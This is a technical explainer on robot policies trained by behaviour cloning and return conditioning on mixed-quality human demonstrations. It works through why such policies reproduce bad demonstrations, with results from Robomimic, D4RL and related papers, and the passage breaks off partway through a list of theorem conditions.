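# Generative Policies Trained on Mixed-Quality Demonstrations, and What Low-Temperature Sampling Recovers

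## Background: policies that learn by modelling recorded behaviour

A generative policy is a model that controls an agent, such as a robot or game character, by sampling actions from a probability distribution learned from recordings of earlier behaviour. The approach is common in robotics, where people perform a task by operating a robot remotely and engineers train a neural network on the recordings. These recordings usually vary in quality. Some contain mistakes or failed attempts, and a network that models its training data accurately will model those too.

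One suggestion for recovering good behaviour from such a network is to favour the outputs to which it gives the highest probability. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) made this suggestion for a planning model they called Decision Diffuser, in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* Judging how much good behaviour this can recover requires some vocabulary.

### States, actions and a cup

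For a robot arm picking up a cup, the *state* $s$ at each moment includes the angles of the joints, the position of the cup, and whether the gripper is open. (A real robot receives only camera images and sensor readings, but the distinction matters little here, so "state" covers both.) An *action* $a$ is a command, such as lowering the gripper by a centimetre or closing it. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one attempt. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$.

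The *demonstrator* is the person, program or earlier policy whose behaviour was recorded. Here the demonstrators are human operators. Careful operators line the gripper up with the cup before closing it, while careless ones close it too early, or knock the cup sideways and try again.

If somebody scores the attempts, each time step $t$ carries a reward $r_t$, and the *return* of the trajectory is the total:

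$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is 1 when the cup leaves the table and 0 otherwise, a clean grasp earns slightly more than a fumbled one that succeeds late, and a failed attempt earns nothing.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to turn recordings into a policy is *behaviour cloning*: adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ until the demonstrators' actions have high probability. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. The likelihood of the dataset is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to all the recorded actions. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so one works with the sum of their logarithms, which peaks at the same $\theta$. Flip the sign, take the average, and the result is the loss that Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical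 AI*, give for probabilistic policies, here in lighter notation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. Suppose that in some recorded state the operator closed the gripper. A policy that gives closing a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11 at that step, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs 2.30. For a finite list of actions this is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with the demonstrator's action as the correct label, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out.

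The training objective contains no reward, so a careless operator's premature grasp counts as a correct label just as much as a careful operator's good grasp does.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, measured the effect with human operators. Six people of varying skill controlled simulated robot arms remotely, each recording 50 demonstrations per task, and the researchers grouped the operators into better, okay and worse pairs. On a task of moving a drink can between bins, plain behaviour cloning succeeded 83.3% of the time when trained on the better pair's 100 recordings and 56.7% when trained on the worse pair's. Training on both sets gave 76.0%, lower than the better pair's recordings alone despite using twice the data. On a harder task, fitting a square nut over a rod, adding the worse pair's data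 to the better pair's lowered the success rate from 58.7% to 46.7%.

But the same additions helped a recurrent policy, which takes in recent history as well as the current state. Its score on the nut task rose from 66.0% to 73.3%. So whether weak demonstrations help or hurt, and by how much, depends on the model trained on them.

A policy trained by behaviour cloning can also fail without having copied a bad demonstration, because the recordings cover only the states that demonstrators visited. A slightly misaligned grasp can put the arm in a state that no recording covers, where the next action is likely to be worse still. Gao and colleagues note that for this reason a low imitation error does not guarantee success at the task. Failures of this kind are easy to mistake for the effects of bad data.

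### Models that keep more than one way of doing the task

Careful operators also differ from one another, with some grasping the cup by the handle and others by the rim. A network that outputs a single action and trains on squared error will learn the average of the two grasps, which may miss the cup. Each distinct way of doing the task is a peak, or *mode*, in the distribution of recorded behaviour. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes the same problem with the bell-shaped (Gaussian) policies standard in much of reinforcement learning: when an obstacle can be passed on the left or the right, a single Gaussian tends to centre on the obstacle. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source robot-learning library, therefore treats behaviour cloning as a task for generative models that can represent several modes at once. Two families of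 these models dominate.

**Autoregressive models** produce one piece of output at a time. The designer cuts each continuous command into discrete bins, so that an action becomes a short string of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and the network predicts each token from the tokens before it:

$$p_\theta(a_{1:N} \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{N} p_\theta(a_j \mid a_{<j},\, s).$$

RT-2 and OpenVLA, two well-known robot models of this kind, use six tokens for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper. At every position, the network outputs an explicit probability for each candidate token. An engineer can reshape these probabilities before sampling, as the temperature setting does in a language model.

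**Diffusion models** generate a whole block of numbers at once, such as the next 50 commands or a plan made of future states. Training adds a random amount of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to a recorded block $x$ and trains the network to predict that noise, with the loss $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2$. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the predicted noise until a clean block remains. The usual version also adds a little fresh noise back at each step.

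In this way, the network learns the *score*, up to a scale factor and a change of sign. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines the score as the gradient of the log density, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$. At any point $x$, it gives the direction in which the density increases fastest. Denoising therefore moves samples, with some noise, towards regions where recorded behaviour is dense.

**Flow-matching models** are closely related to diffusion models. The network learns a velocity at each point, and sampling follows these velocities from a random starting point to a finished block of actions. The standard version adds no noise during sampling, so all the randomness comes from the starting point. It also tends to need fewer steps than diffusion. Nahim and colleagues say diffusion policies take 5 to 100 network evaluations per action, whereas $\pi_{0.7}$, a flow-based robot model from the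 company Physical Intelligence, produces 50 commands in five steps.

Diffusion and flow models do not output a list of probabilities, so estimating the likelihood of a given action takes extra computation or an approximation. Making an autoregressive policy prefer likely outputs is therefore a one-line change, but for a diffusion policy someone must first define what that preference means.

### Conditional policies, and why anyone trains on bad data

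Deleting careless operators' recordings would often leave too little data. Gao and colleagues report that in AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposes tasks for robots, attempts succeeded 82% of the time under human remote control, 21% under scripted programs and less than 5% under RT-2 acting alone. Human control gives good data, but each hour of it takes an hour of a person's time. Robots working without human control can produce attempts in large numbers. In the QT-Opt project, seven arms made more than 580,000 grasp attempts, at first under scripted policies.

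Failed attempts are useful because they show states that skilled operators never get into, including the ones from which a robot has to recover. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) observes that the large public collections of remote-control data still consist mostly of successes, so they contain few examples near the boundary between acceptable and failed behaviour, and that newer collections include failures on purpose.

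*Conditioning* is the usual way to use such data while trying to avoid imitating all of it. Each trajectory gets a label $y$, such as its return or a quality score, and the network learns $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, y)$ instead of $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. In training, $y$ describes the recorded trajectory. When the robot acts, the operator sets $y$ to the value they want it to achieve.

A current example is $\pi_{0.7}$, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained on ordinary demonstrations together with failures, sloppy successes and attempts by their own earlier models. Annotators graded the quality of episodes from 1 to 5, and at run time the prompt always specifies a 5. Ai and colleagues warn that without this kind of context, training would produce a model that "averages together different modes in the dataset". When they withheld the earlier models' attempts from training, performance fell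 on every task they compared. This is decent evidence for collecting robots' own data but weaker evidence for collecting bad data, because the withheld attempts included runs by specialist models that reinforcement learning had already made very good.

### Imitation, offline reinforcement learning and D4RL

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to imitate whatever the demonstrators did. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses a similar fixed set of recordings, with rewards attached, but trains a policy to achieve the highest return. The policy may therefore surpass every demonstrator. If one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, an offline method can in principle combine them into a policy that goes from A to C. Researchers call this stitching.

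Most offline methods estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Nahim and colleagues give the ideal solution when one also penalises straying from the demonstrators' own distribution $\mu$:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on value. Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Say 60% of operators close the gripper too early, with a value of 0.2, and 40% wait, with a value of 0.9. At $\beta = 5$ the improved policy waits about 96% of the time, even though waiting was the minority choice. The catch is that somebody has to estimate $Q$ from a fixed dataset, and the estimates can go badly wrong for actions that the data barely cover. Return-conditioned models such as Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from past states and a desired return, use the rewards only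 as labels and skip $Q$ altogether.

The standard place to compare these methods is D4RL, a collection of datasets and simulated tasks from Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*. Its normalised score is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}},$$

so that 0 matches an agent that acts at random and 100 matches a reference expert. Scores above 100 are possible. The tasks that matter most for mixed-quality data involve three simulated running robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and three kinds of recording. The table gives dataset sizes from the original release and the behaviour-cloning scores that Ajay and colleagues list.

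| Dataset | Where the recordings come from | Time steps | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | One policy whose training stopped early | 1 million | 42.6 | 52.9 | 75.3 |
| Medium-replay | Everything tried in training up to the medium level | 100,000 to 200,000 | 36.6 | 18.1 | 26.0 |
| Medium-expert | Expert and weaker recordings in equal parts | 2 million | 55.2 | 52.5 | 107.5 |

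*Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the medium policy at about a third of expert performance, which looks like a loose figure given the first row of the table. On Hopper, behaviour cloning gets no benefit from the expert data that makes up half of the medium-expert dataset, scoring 52.5 with it and 52.9 without it. On Walker2d, the same method reaches expert level with the same kind of mixture.

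Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, still call D4RL the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, but it depends on software that nobody maintains. They have regenerated many of its datasets. Their separate set of running-robot data uses stronger experts, so a score of 100 there means a higher return than in D4RL. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024 and uses a harder suite, OGBench. The older scores remain useful for comparing methods on the same data, which is their purpose here.

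### The proposal of 2022

Ajay and colleagues wanted the benefits of offline reinforcement learning without having to estimate $Q$, so they started with a diffusion model conditioned on return. They wrote that because the dataset consists of suboptimal trajectories, the model "will be polluted by such sub-optimal behaviors", even though it can be conditioned on a high return. To extract high-likelihood trajectories, they strengthened the conditioning on return and made sampling less random. They reported that these trajectories "correspond to the best set of behaviors in the dataset".

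That last step needs examining because, in a model of recorded behaviour, likelihood reflects how often demonstrators did something, while return measures how well it turned out. With the invented numbers above, the most likely action is to close the gripper too early. Conditioning on a high return may or may not make a better action more likely than this one, and the proposal depends on whether it does.

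## Why a model trained on mixed demonstrations reproduces the bad ones

A policy trained by behaviour cloning learns how often its demonstrators took each action, whether or not the action was good. If it learns this perfectly, it makes their mistakes as often as they did. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which studies when a model can outperform the people it learned from, gives a short proof of this. Its experiments use chess, but the proof applies to any model that chooses from a finite list of outputs.

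### The ideal clone is an average

Suppose that $n$ demonstrators contribute equally to a dataset, and that demonstrator $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu_i(a \mid s)$. Pooling their recordings mixes these distributions:

$$\bar\mu(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu_i(a \mid s).$$

For a policy $\pi$, the expected behaviour-cloning loss in state $s$ is the cross-entropy between $\bar\mu$ and $\pi$, which splits into two terms:

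$$-\sum_a \bar\mu(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s) = H(\bar\mu) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\mu \,\|\, \pi).$$

The entropy $H(\bar\mu)$ depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when $\pi$ equals $\bar\mu$ and positive otherwise, so the policy with the lowest possible loss is $\bar\mu$. If one operator closes the gripper too early 5% of the time and another does so 45% of the time, the ideal clone does it 25% of the time. A bigger network or longer training only brings the clone closer to 25%.

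Now let each action earn a reward $r(s,a)$. The expected reward of a policy in state $s$ is $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)$, which is linear in the probabilities. The clone's expected reward $R(\bar\mu)$ over any fixed set of test states is then the average of the demonstrators' own:

$$R(\bar\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\mu_i) \le \max_i R(\mu_i).$$

Zhang and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that at least one demonstrator always does at least as well as the clone. The clone matches the best demonstrator only if all the demonstrators are equally good.

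The proof assumes that all demonstrators face the same distribution of inputs, that every input can occur, and that each demonstrator is equally likely to supply the answer to any of them. It also assumes that the learner has unlimited data and can represent any function. The assumption of equal contributions can be relaxed, because a weighted average also cannot exceed its largest member, but each demonstrator's weight must be the same for every input.

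Suppose one operator always succeeds with mugs and always fails with bowls, while another does the reverse. On an even mix of objects, each succeeds half the time. If both record equally many attempts with each object, a policy cloned from their recordings also succeeds half the time. If each operator instead makes 90% of the recordings for the object they are good at, the clone succeeds 90% of the time and beats both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uneven sampling may allow this and leave the analysis to future work.

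### Fifty steps without a mistake

Proposition 1 applies to one output at a time, but a robot has to get a long series of actions right. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step is free of errors. An error does not end the attempt or affect later steps. Careless operators supply 70% of the data and make errors on 5% of steps, while careful operators supply the other 30% and make errors on 1%.

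| Who acts | Errors per step | Chance of 50 clean steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful operators | 1% | $0.99^{50}$ | 60% |
| Careless operators | 5% | $0.95^{50}$ | 8% |
| Clone without memory | 3.8% | $0.962^{50}$ | 14% |
| Clone that infers from history whom it is imitating | Varies | $0.7 \times 0.95^{50} + 0.3 \times 0.99^{50}$ | 24% |

The clone without memory uses only the current state, which doesn't reveal who was operating. At every step it behaves like a careless operator with probability 0.7, so its error rate is $0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 1\% = 3.8\%$. A typical attempt mixes about 35 careless steps with 15 careful ones, which no operator did.

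A clone that conditions perfectly on the history reproduces whole attempts in their original proportions. In effect, 30% of its attempts are careful from start to finish, and 60% of those succeed. At the first step, the history doesn't yet show which kind of attempt it is, so the clone starts with the same 3.8% error rate. After 49 clean steps, the probability that it is imitating a careful operator has risen from 30% to 76%, and its error rate has fallen to about 2%. If it errs on the first step, that probability drops to 8% and its error rate rises to 4.7%, because careless operators make most of the mistakes.

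Memory raises the success rate from 14% to 24% because success over 50 steps depends heavily on consistency, so a few very careful attempts produce more successes than many middling ones. Memory does not close the remaining gap to the careful operators' 60%, because most of the demonstrations are careless and the training objective does not favor the careful ones.

Proposition 1 applies again if a whole attempt is treated as a single output, and 24% is exactly the weighted average of 60% and 8%. The clone without memory falls below that average, but in other tasks it can do better than every demonstrator. In a two-step task where operator A always gets the first step right and the second wrong, and operator B does the opposite, both operators always fail. A clone without memory has an even chance of being right at each step, so it succeeds a quarter of the time. A clone with memory follows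 whichever operator it copied in the first step, so it fails every time.

Trained models may well make inferences of this kind. Zhang and colleagues plotted their chess model's internal representations and concluded that they capture the players' identities as well as who is winning.

In the 50-step example, even careless operators get each step right 95% of the time. If each step has one correct action, a policy that always took the most likely action would never make a mistake. In their other propositions, Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which lowering the temperature exploits this.

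### Mistakes lead to unfamiliar states

In practice an error usually affects later steps. If it didn't, the clone without memory would make an average of 1.9 errors per attempt. If instead the first error put the arm in a state unlike anything in the recordings, and every later step also went wrong, the average would be 28 bad steps. A clone of the careful operators alone would average 0.5 bad steps in the first case and 11 in the second. Real tasks fall in between, but careless data and drift into unfamiliar states make each other worse.

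*Outcome-Sensitive Motion Search for Impact-Aware Dexterous Catching* (2026) describes two established remedies. DAgger lets the learner act and collects training data in the states it reaches. DART disturbs the expert during the demonstrations so that the recordings include states that errors lead to. The problem is acute in catching, the paper's subject, where a small deviation near contact can change the outcome considerably.

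Careless operators accidentally reach states they must recover from. If an operator knocks a cup sideways and then picks it up, the trajectory contains both a mistake and a recovery, and a policy cloned from it learns both.

### Noise, hesitation, wrong strategies and failures

"Low quality" covers several faults. One is random noise in execution, which scatters actions in many directions around a reasonable one, so no particular wrong action becomes common.

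Hesitant operators finish the task, but slowly. On the nut-fitting task, Mandlekar and colleagues recorded average lengths of 185 time steps for the better pair of operators, 265 for the okay pair and 357 for the worse pair. The behaviour-cloning loss averages over time steps, so slow operators get more weight. If a dataset contains equal numbers of attempts by the better and worse pairs, about two thirds of its steps come from the worse pair. Pauses are the extreme case, because the state barely changes while an operator waits, and the dataset gains many examples of doing nothing in nearly the same state.

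*AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined each step of 70 successful human demonstrations of inserting a tube, and flagged 978 steps as detours, 484 as hesitation and 294 as jerky movement. It then compared these labels with value estimates that a network had learned from a reward for success alone. Hesitant steps fell in the lower-valued half of their trajectory 71% of the time and detours 64%, but jerky steps only 51%, which is chance level. A reward for success can therefore help identify wasted time, since delay makes success come later, but it contains almost no information about rough movement.

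By contrast, the errors in a consistently wrong strategy all point the same way. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot sort red blocks into the left bin and blue blocks into the right, using 50 correct demonstrations and 200 with the colours reversed. A diffusion policy trained only on the correct demonstrations placed 61.9% of the blocks in a bin, almost always the correct one. When trained on both datasets, the policy placed 87.2% of the blocks, but only 26.0% of those went into the correct bin. The reversed demonstrations had improved its grasping but also taught it the wrong sorting rule, and overall success fell from 61.0% to 22.7%.

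That fall is surprisingly large. Wei and colleagues had tuned each dataset's weight in the loss, and in the best setting the correct demonstrations had 90% of the weight. Averaging alone would then put about 90% of the placed blocks in the right bin. One possible reason for the shortfall is that, with only 50 correct demonstrations, many of the states the robot encounters may resemble only those in the wrong demonstrations.

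Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, reports a similar departure from the average. A real robot had to get a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by picking it up and moving it first. The data contained twice as many demonstrations of sliding as of the other method. A policy that matched this mixture would have slid the bin two thirds of the time, but the trained diffusion policy always slid it. The sliding demonstrations were fine when the operators made them, but Agia then changed the distribution of weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the policy failed in every attempt.

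In both experiments, the policy was skewed further towards the behaviour with more recordings than the averaging result predicts. Two cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but they are a reason to treat $\bar\mu$ as an idealisation.

The most direct way to test whether a clone copies bad outcomes is to train it on demonstrations that include failures. Mandlekar and colleagues had one experienced operator record two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, one putting a can in the correct bin and the other throwing it out of the workspace. When trained on all 200 attempts, plain behaviour cloning succeeded 64.0% of the time and a recurrent policy 70.0%. The recurrent policy succeeds almost every time when it is trained on 100 good demonstrations instead.

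An ideal clone would succeed half the time here. The scores are higher, possibly only because Mandlekar and colleagues evaluated each policy 40 times during training, with 50 attempts each time, and reported the best result. A policy with a constant true success rate of 50% would score about 65% this way.

### What the Robomimic comparisons show

Mandlekar and colleagues' Robomimic datasets also allow a broader comparison, between proficient-human and multi-human data. The proficient-human data come from experienced operators, with 200 demonstrations by one person on the nut task. The multi-human data are the 300 demonstrations by the six operators already described. Five years later, *WarmPrior* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained flow-matching policies on the same datasets, leaving out the two easiest tasks, on which such policies already succeed nearly every time. The table gives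 success rates for the nut task and for a harder one in which two arms pass a hammer between them. The Kang rows are for that paper's baseline policy with nine network evaluations per block of actions.

| Task | Policy | Proficient-human | Multi-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut | Mandlekar, plain behaviour cloning | 78.7% | 52.7% |
| Nut | Mandlekar, recurrent | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Nut | Kang, flow matching, exact object positions | 86.7% | 65.9% |
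| Nut | Kang, flow matching, camera images | 86.9% | 76.1% |
| Hammer | Mandlekar, plain behaviour cloning | 17.3% | 11.3% |
| Hammer | Mandlekar, recurrent | 71.3% | 65.3% |
| Hammer | Kang, flow matching, exact object positions | 34.1% | 16.3% |
| Hammer | Kang, flow matching, camera images | 92.8% | 74.8% |

The two groups scored their policies differently, so scores can be compared only within a row. The gaps in the 2026 results range from 11 to 21 points, so newer generative policies still have the problem. A shortage of data doesn't explain the gap on the nut task, because the multi-human set there is 50% larger.

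The multi-human data vary in style as well as quality because they come from six people. The quality tiers, one for each pair of operators, are a cleaner comparison. On the nut task, plain behaviour cloning scored 58.7% with the better pair's data, 27.3% with the okay pair's and 22.0% with the worse pair's. The recurrent policy scored 66.0%, 45.3% and 39.3%. In both cases, most of the drop was between better and okay, so demonstrations do not have to be terrible to make a policy much worse.

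Proposition 1 compares a clone with its demonstrators, and these results do not test it. The recordings in all the tiers end in success, so an ideal clone with memory would succeed nearly every time, though sometimes slowly. The trained clones fall short because they learn imperfectly from 100 recordings and then drift into states that the recordings do not cover. Slow and erratic demonstrations appear to make both problems worse.

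The recurrent policy loses only 6 points on multi-human data in either task, which fits the 50-step example: a network that takes in recent history can stay with one operator's way of working. Kang and colleagues' method partly supports this. It starts each round of sampling from the policy's recent actions, or from its earlier forecast of its next actions, instead of from pure noise. With exact object positions as input, using the forecast raised the nut task score by 6.8 points on multi-human data and 1.4 on proficient-human data. But on the hammer task it raised the scores by 8.0 and 9.2 points respectively, so keeping to one style cannot be the whole explanation.

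### Replacing clean demonstrations with noisy ones

In the Robomimic mixtures, adding weak demonstrations also increased the amount of data. Tang and colleagues instead kept the total fixed by replacing good demonstrations with bad ones. They used four tasks from DexArt, in which a simulated robot hand operates objects with moving parts, such as a laptop or a tap. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning that already succeeded nearly every time.

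To make bad demonstrations, Tang and colleagues added random disturbances to the experts' actions. Each disturbance partly carried over into the next time step, so the hand drifted instead of trembling. They adjusted the strength for each task until the experts' success rate fell below 20%, with final rates of 14% to 19%. They then trained several kinds of policy on datasets with a growing share of these noisy attempts.

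Every method got worse as the share of noisy demonstrations grew, and plain behaviour cloning deteriorated fastest on all four tasks. Tang and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to actions with a high estimated value, declined least. They also compared the generated actions with the demonstrations in a two-dimensional projection, using 50 clean and 50 noisy demonstrations of the bucket task. The cloned policy's actions spread across both groups, as the averaging result predicts.

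Learning more accurately would not have kept the clone from reproducing the noisy actions, but the information needed to separate them from the clean ones was available. A value estimate trained only on whether attempts succeeded ranked a random clean action above a random noisy one about 88% of the time.

Even with clean demonstrations from nearly perfect experts, the strongest behaviour-cloning baseline averaged only 54.7% on these tasks. The experiment therefore measures how much bad data adds to an already large imitation error.

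Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that their noise is an imperfect stand-in for human behaviour. It tests noisy execution but not a bad choice of strategy, and it does not reproduce the indirect paths, repeated grasps and pauses of real operators. The block-sorting and recycling-bin experiments suggest that strategy errors could behave quite differently.

### When weak demonstrations help

Wei and colleagues found a case in which adding lower-quality demonstrations helped. A simulated point had to cross a maze, and they had 50 smooth routes from one planning program and 5,000 jittery routes from another that needs less computation. A policy trained on the smooth routes alone reached the goal 57.5% of the time. Adding the jittery routes raised this to 99.4%, but also made the motion rougher, increasing average squared acceleration from 31.9 to 62.2. The jittery routes covered far more of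 the maze, and most of them were wrong only in their small movements.

A diffusion policy can keep the benefit of the jittery routes without their roughness, because it determines the overall route at high noise levels and the fine movement at low ones. Wei and colleagues therefore trained on the jittery routes only at high noise levels, which gave 99.5% success with an acceleration score of 31.0. For the block-sorting task, they used the wrongly sorted demonstrations only at low noise levels. The policy kept the grasping skill and the correct sorting rule, and its success rate reached 93.3%. Both results required knowing in advance which dataset was weaker and choosing suitable noise levels for it.

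Weak demonstrations can also be useful on Robomimic. Agia trained diffusion policies on the multi-human data after removing some of the demonstrations. Removing demonstrations could improve the policy on the hammer task, but removing almost any of them made it worse on the nut task. Datasets with higher-rated demonstrations did not always produce better policies. These results complicate data filtering, which discards weak demonstrations before training.

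Imperfect recordings plausibly help because they contain recoveries from mistakes, although these comparisons do not separate this effect from the benefit of having more data. *PGDG* (2026), a paper on two-armed robots, cites an argument from an earlier project, RaC, that standard demonstrations contain too few failures and corrections. PGDG's method generates recovery movements around successful behaviour and checks them against the physics of the task before training.

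Generated recoveries have an advantage over a careless operator's because they need not include the mistake that made the recovery necessary. DART offers a similar advantage with human demonstrators. It disturbs the movement, much as Tang and colleagues did, but trains the policy on the action the expert intended rather than the disturbed action the robot carried out. The policy therefore learns how to recover from the state that follows an error without learning to make the error.

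## Conditioning on return or quality, and how bad behaviour still gets through

Conditioning lets a policy's user ask for behaviour like that in the good demonstrations in its training data. How much bad behaviour this removes depends on how well the label separates good from bad and how much bad behaviour the data contain.

### The base rate stays in the formula

If a model learns the labelled data perfectly and someone asks for label $y$, it generates trajectories in the same proportions as the recordings that carry that label. Bayes' rule gives these proportions:

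$$p(\tau \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \tau)\,p(\tau)}{p(y)} \;\propto\; p(y \mid \tau)\,p(\tau).$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the distribution that an unconditional clone would learn, including the bad trajectories, and $p(y \mid \tau)$ is the probability that trajectory $\tau$ gets the label. The denominator is the same for every trajectory, so conditioning only reweights the demonstrators' behaviour. A kind of bad trajectory disappears only if it never gets the label.

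Suppose 30% of recorded episodes are good, and annotators give the label "good" to 90% of the good episodes and 20% of the bad ones. Out of every 100 episodes, 27 good ones and 14 bad ones then carry the label. A model that fits this data perfectly and is conditioned on "good" will produce good behaviour 27 times in 41, or 66% of the time. That is far better than 30%, but about a third of the attempts are still bad because of labelling errors. With the same annotators and only 3% good episodes, the model would produce good behaviour 12% of the time.

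The rule also applies to single actions. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that results from conditioning on a return $R$ with unlimited data:

$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{p(R \mid s, a)}{p(R \mid s)},$$

where $\mu$ is the demonstrators' own policy. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same expression for returns on a continuous scale. A mistake that is common, and that only slightly lowers the chance of the requested return, stays common.

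### Wrong labels and coarse labels

In the annotator example, passing bad episodes does more harm than rejecting good ones. Passing every good episode would raise the share of good behaviour only from 66% to 68%, while halving the rate at which bad episodes pass would raise it to 79%. When most of the data are bad, a strict annotator is more useful than a generous one, although strictness leaves fewer examples with the label.

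A label can also be correct but too coarse. Suppose operators close the gripper too early in 30% of attempts to pick up a cup and recover in half of those, while every clean attempt succeeds. Of 100 attempts, 85 succeed, and in 15 of those the gripper closed too early. A policy conditioned on success still closes the gripper too early about 18% of the time. The label covers the whole episode and doesn't show which part was bad. A discounted return helps only a little, because a slow, clean attempt may get the same label as a fast, clumsy one.

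Labelling whole trajectories also makes stitching harder, because the good half of a poor trajectory is labelled with the low return of the whole. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that return-conditioned policies cannot stitch in general, even with unlimited data.

### Rare requests and impossible ones

Operators who want the best behaviour will ask for the highest return, where data are usually scarcest. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound how far a policy trained on limited data can fall short of the ideal conditional policy. The bound is inversely proportional to the share of the data with the requested return. A network partly makes up for this scarcity by generalising from trajectories with lower returns. This works well when mediocre attempts involve the same skills as excellent ones, but the network can also pick up mediocre habits.

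One of their examples shows how severe the scarcity can get. The agent chooses between two branches at the start. In the better branch, each correct action earns a reward of 1, but the demonstrator takes it only a tenth of the time. In the worse branch, each correct action earns 0.5, and the demonstrator takes it half the time. A return of 3 needs three correct actions in a row in the better branch, a chance of 1 in 1,000, or six in the worse one, a chance of 1 in 64. Conditioning on a return of 3 therefore mostly selects the worse branch. The same holds for every return that both branches can reach. Only a return above half the number of steps identifies the better branch, and in a 20-step task the demonstrator achieves such a return in fewer than one in ten billion attempts. A method that learns the value of individual steps avoids this problem because it needs examples of each good step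 but not of a whole run of them.

If no trajectory in the data has the requested return, then $p(R \mid s) = 0$ and the formula for the conditional policy divides by zero. The network will still produce actions, but the training data do not determine what they should be, so they may or may not resemble the best recorded behaviour. It is safer to request a good return that occurs reasonably often, although the policy will then also produce more ordinary behaviour.

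### Luck

Even with accurate labels and plenty of data, conditioning on return can select a bad action. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always pays 5. The safe action never returns 10, so every trajectory with that return contains the gamble, however rarely the demonstrators took it. A policy conditioned on a return of 10 therefore always gambles and earns 1 on average. If the demonstrators gambled 1% of the time, plain behaviour cloning would earn 4.96 on average.

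Conditioning on a return of 5 solves this particular problem, but sometimes no target return works. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, both actions return either 1 or 0. With illustrative numbers, the better action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and the demonstrators take it 10% of the time, while the worse action returns 1 with probability 0.1 and they take it 90% of the time. Then 9% of all attempts take the better action and return 1, and another 9% take the worse action and return 1. Conditioning on a return of 1 therefore picks the two actions equally often and averages 0.5, while always taking the better action would average 0.9. Conditioning on 0, the only other possible return, does worse.

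This happens because a trajectory contains both the agent's actions and the environment's responses, and conditioning on the return selects for both. In the trajectories that returned 10, the gamble always succeeded. A policy can copy the actions from those trajectories, but it can't control how the environment responds.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested this on a small gambling task, Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and the puzzle game 2048. It compared return-conditioning with CQL, an offline method that estimates the value of actions, and with a new method, ESPER. ESPER sorts trajectories into groups that carry as little information as possible about chance events, then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. In the gamble example, the two actions would ideally get labels of 1 and 5, and conditioning on the highest label would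 select the safe action. The table gives average scores, where 1 is the highest expected score any policy can achieve.

| Task | Return-conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Return-conditioning fails completely on the task designed to expose its weakness. On the two real games, it does worse than ESPER but doesn't fail completely, and it beats CQL in Connect Four. Paster and colleagues chose all three tasks for their randomness, so the results show that luck matters in these tasks but not how often it matters in others.

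### When conditioning on return does work

Decision Transformer (2021) popularized return-conditioning. It uses a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to predict the next action from the past states and actions and the return still to be earned. The operator sets a target return at the start, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. Earlier methods such as Upside Down RL had conditioned on return without a transformer.

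Brandfonbrener and colleagues set out when this approach finds a good policy, assuming unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Their main theorem has three conditions:

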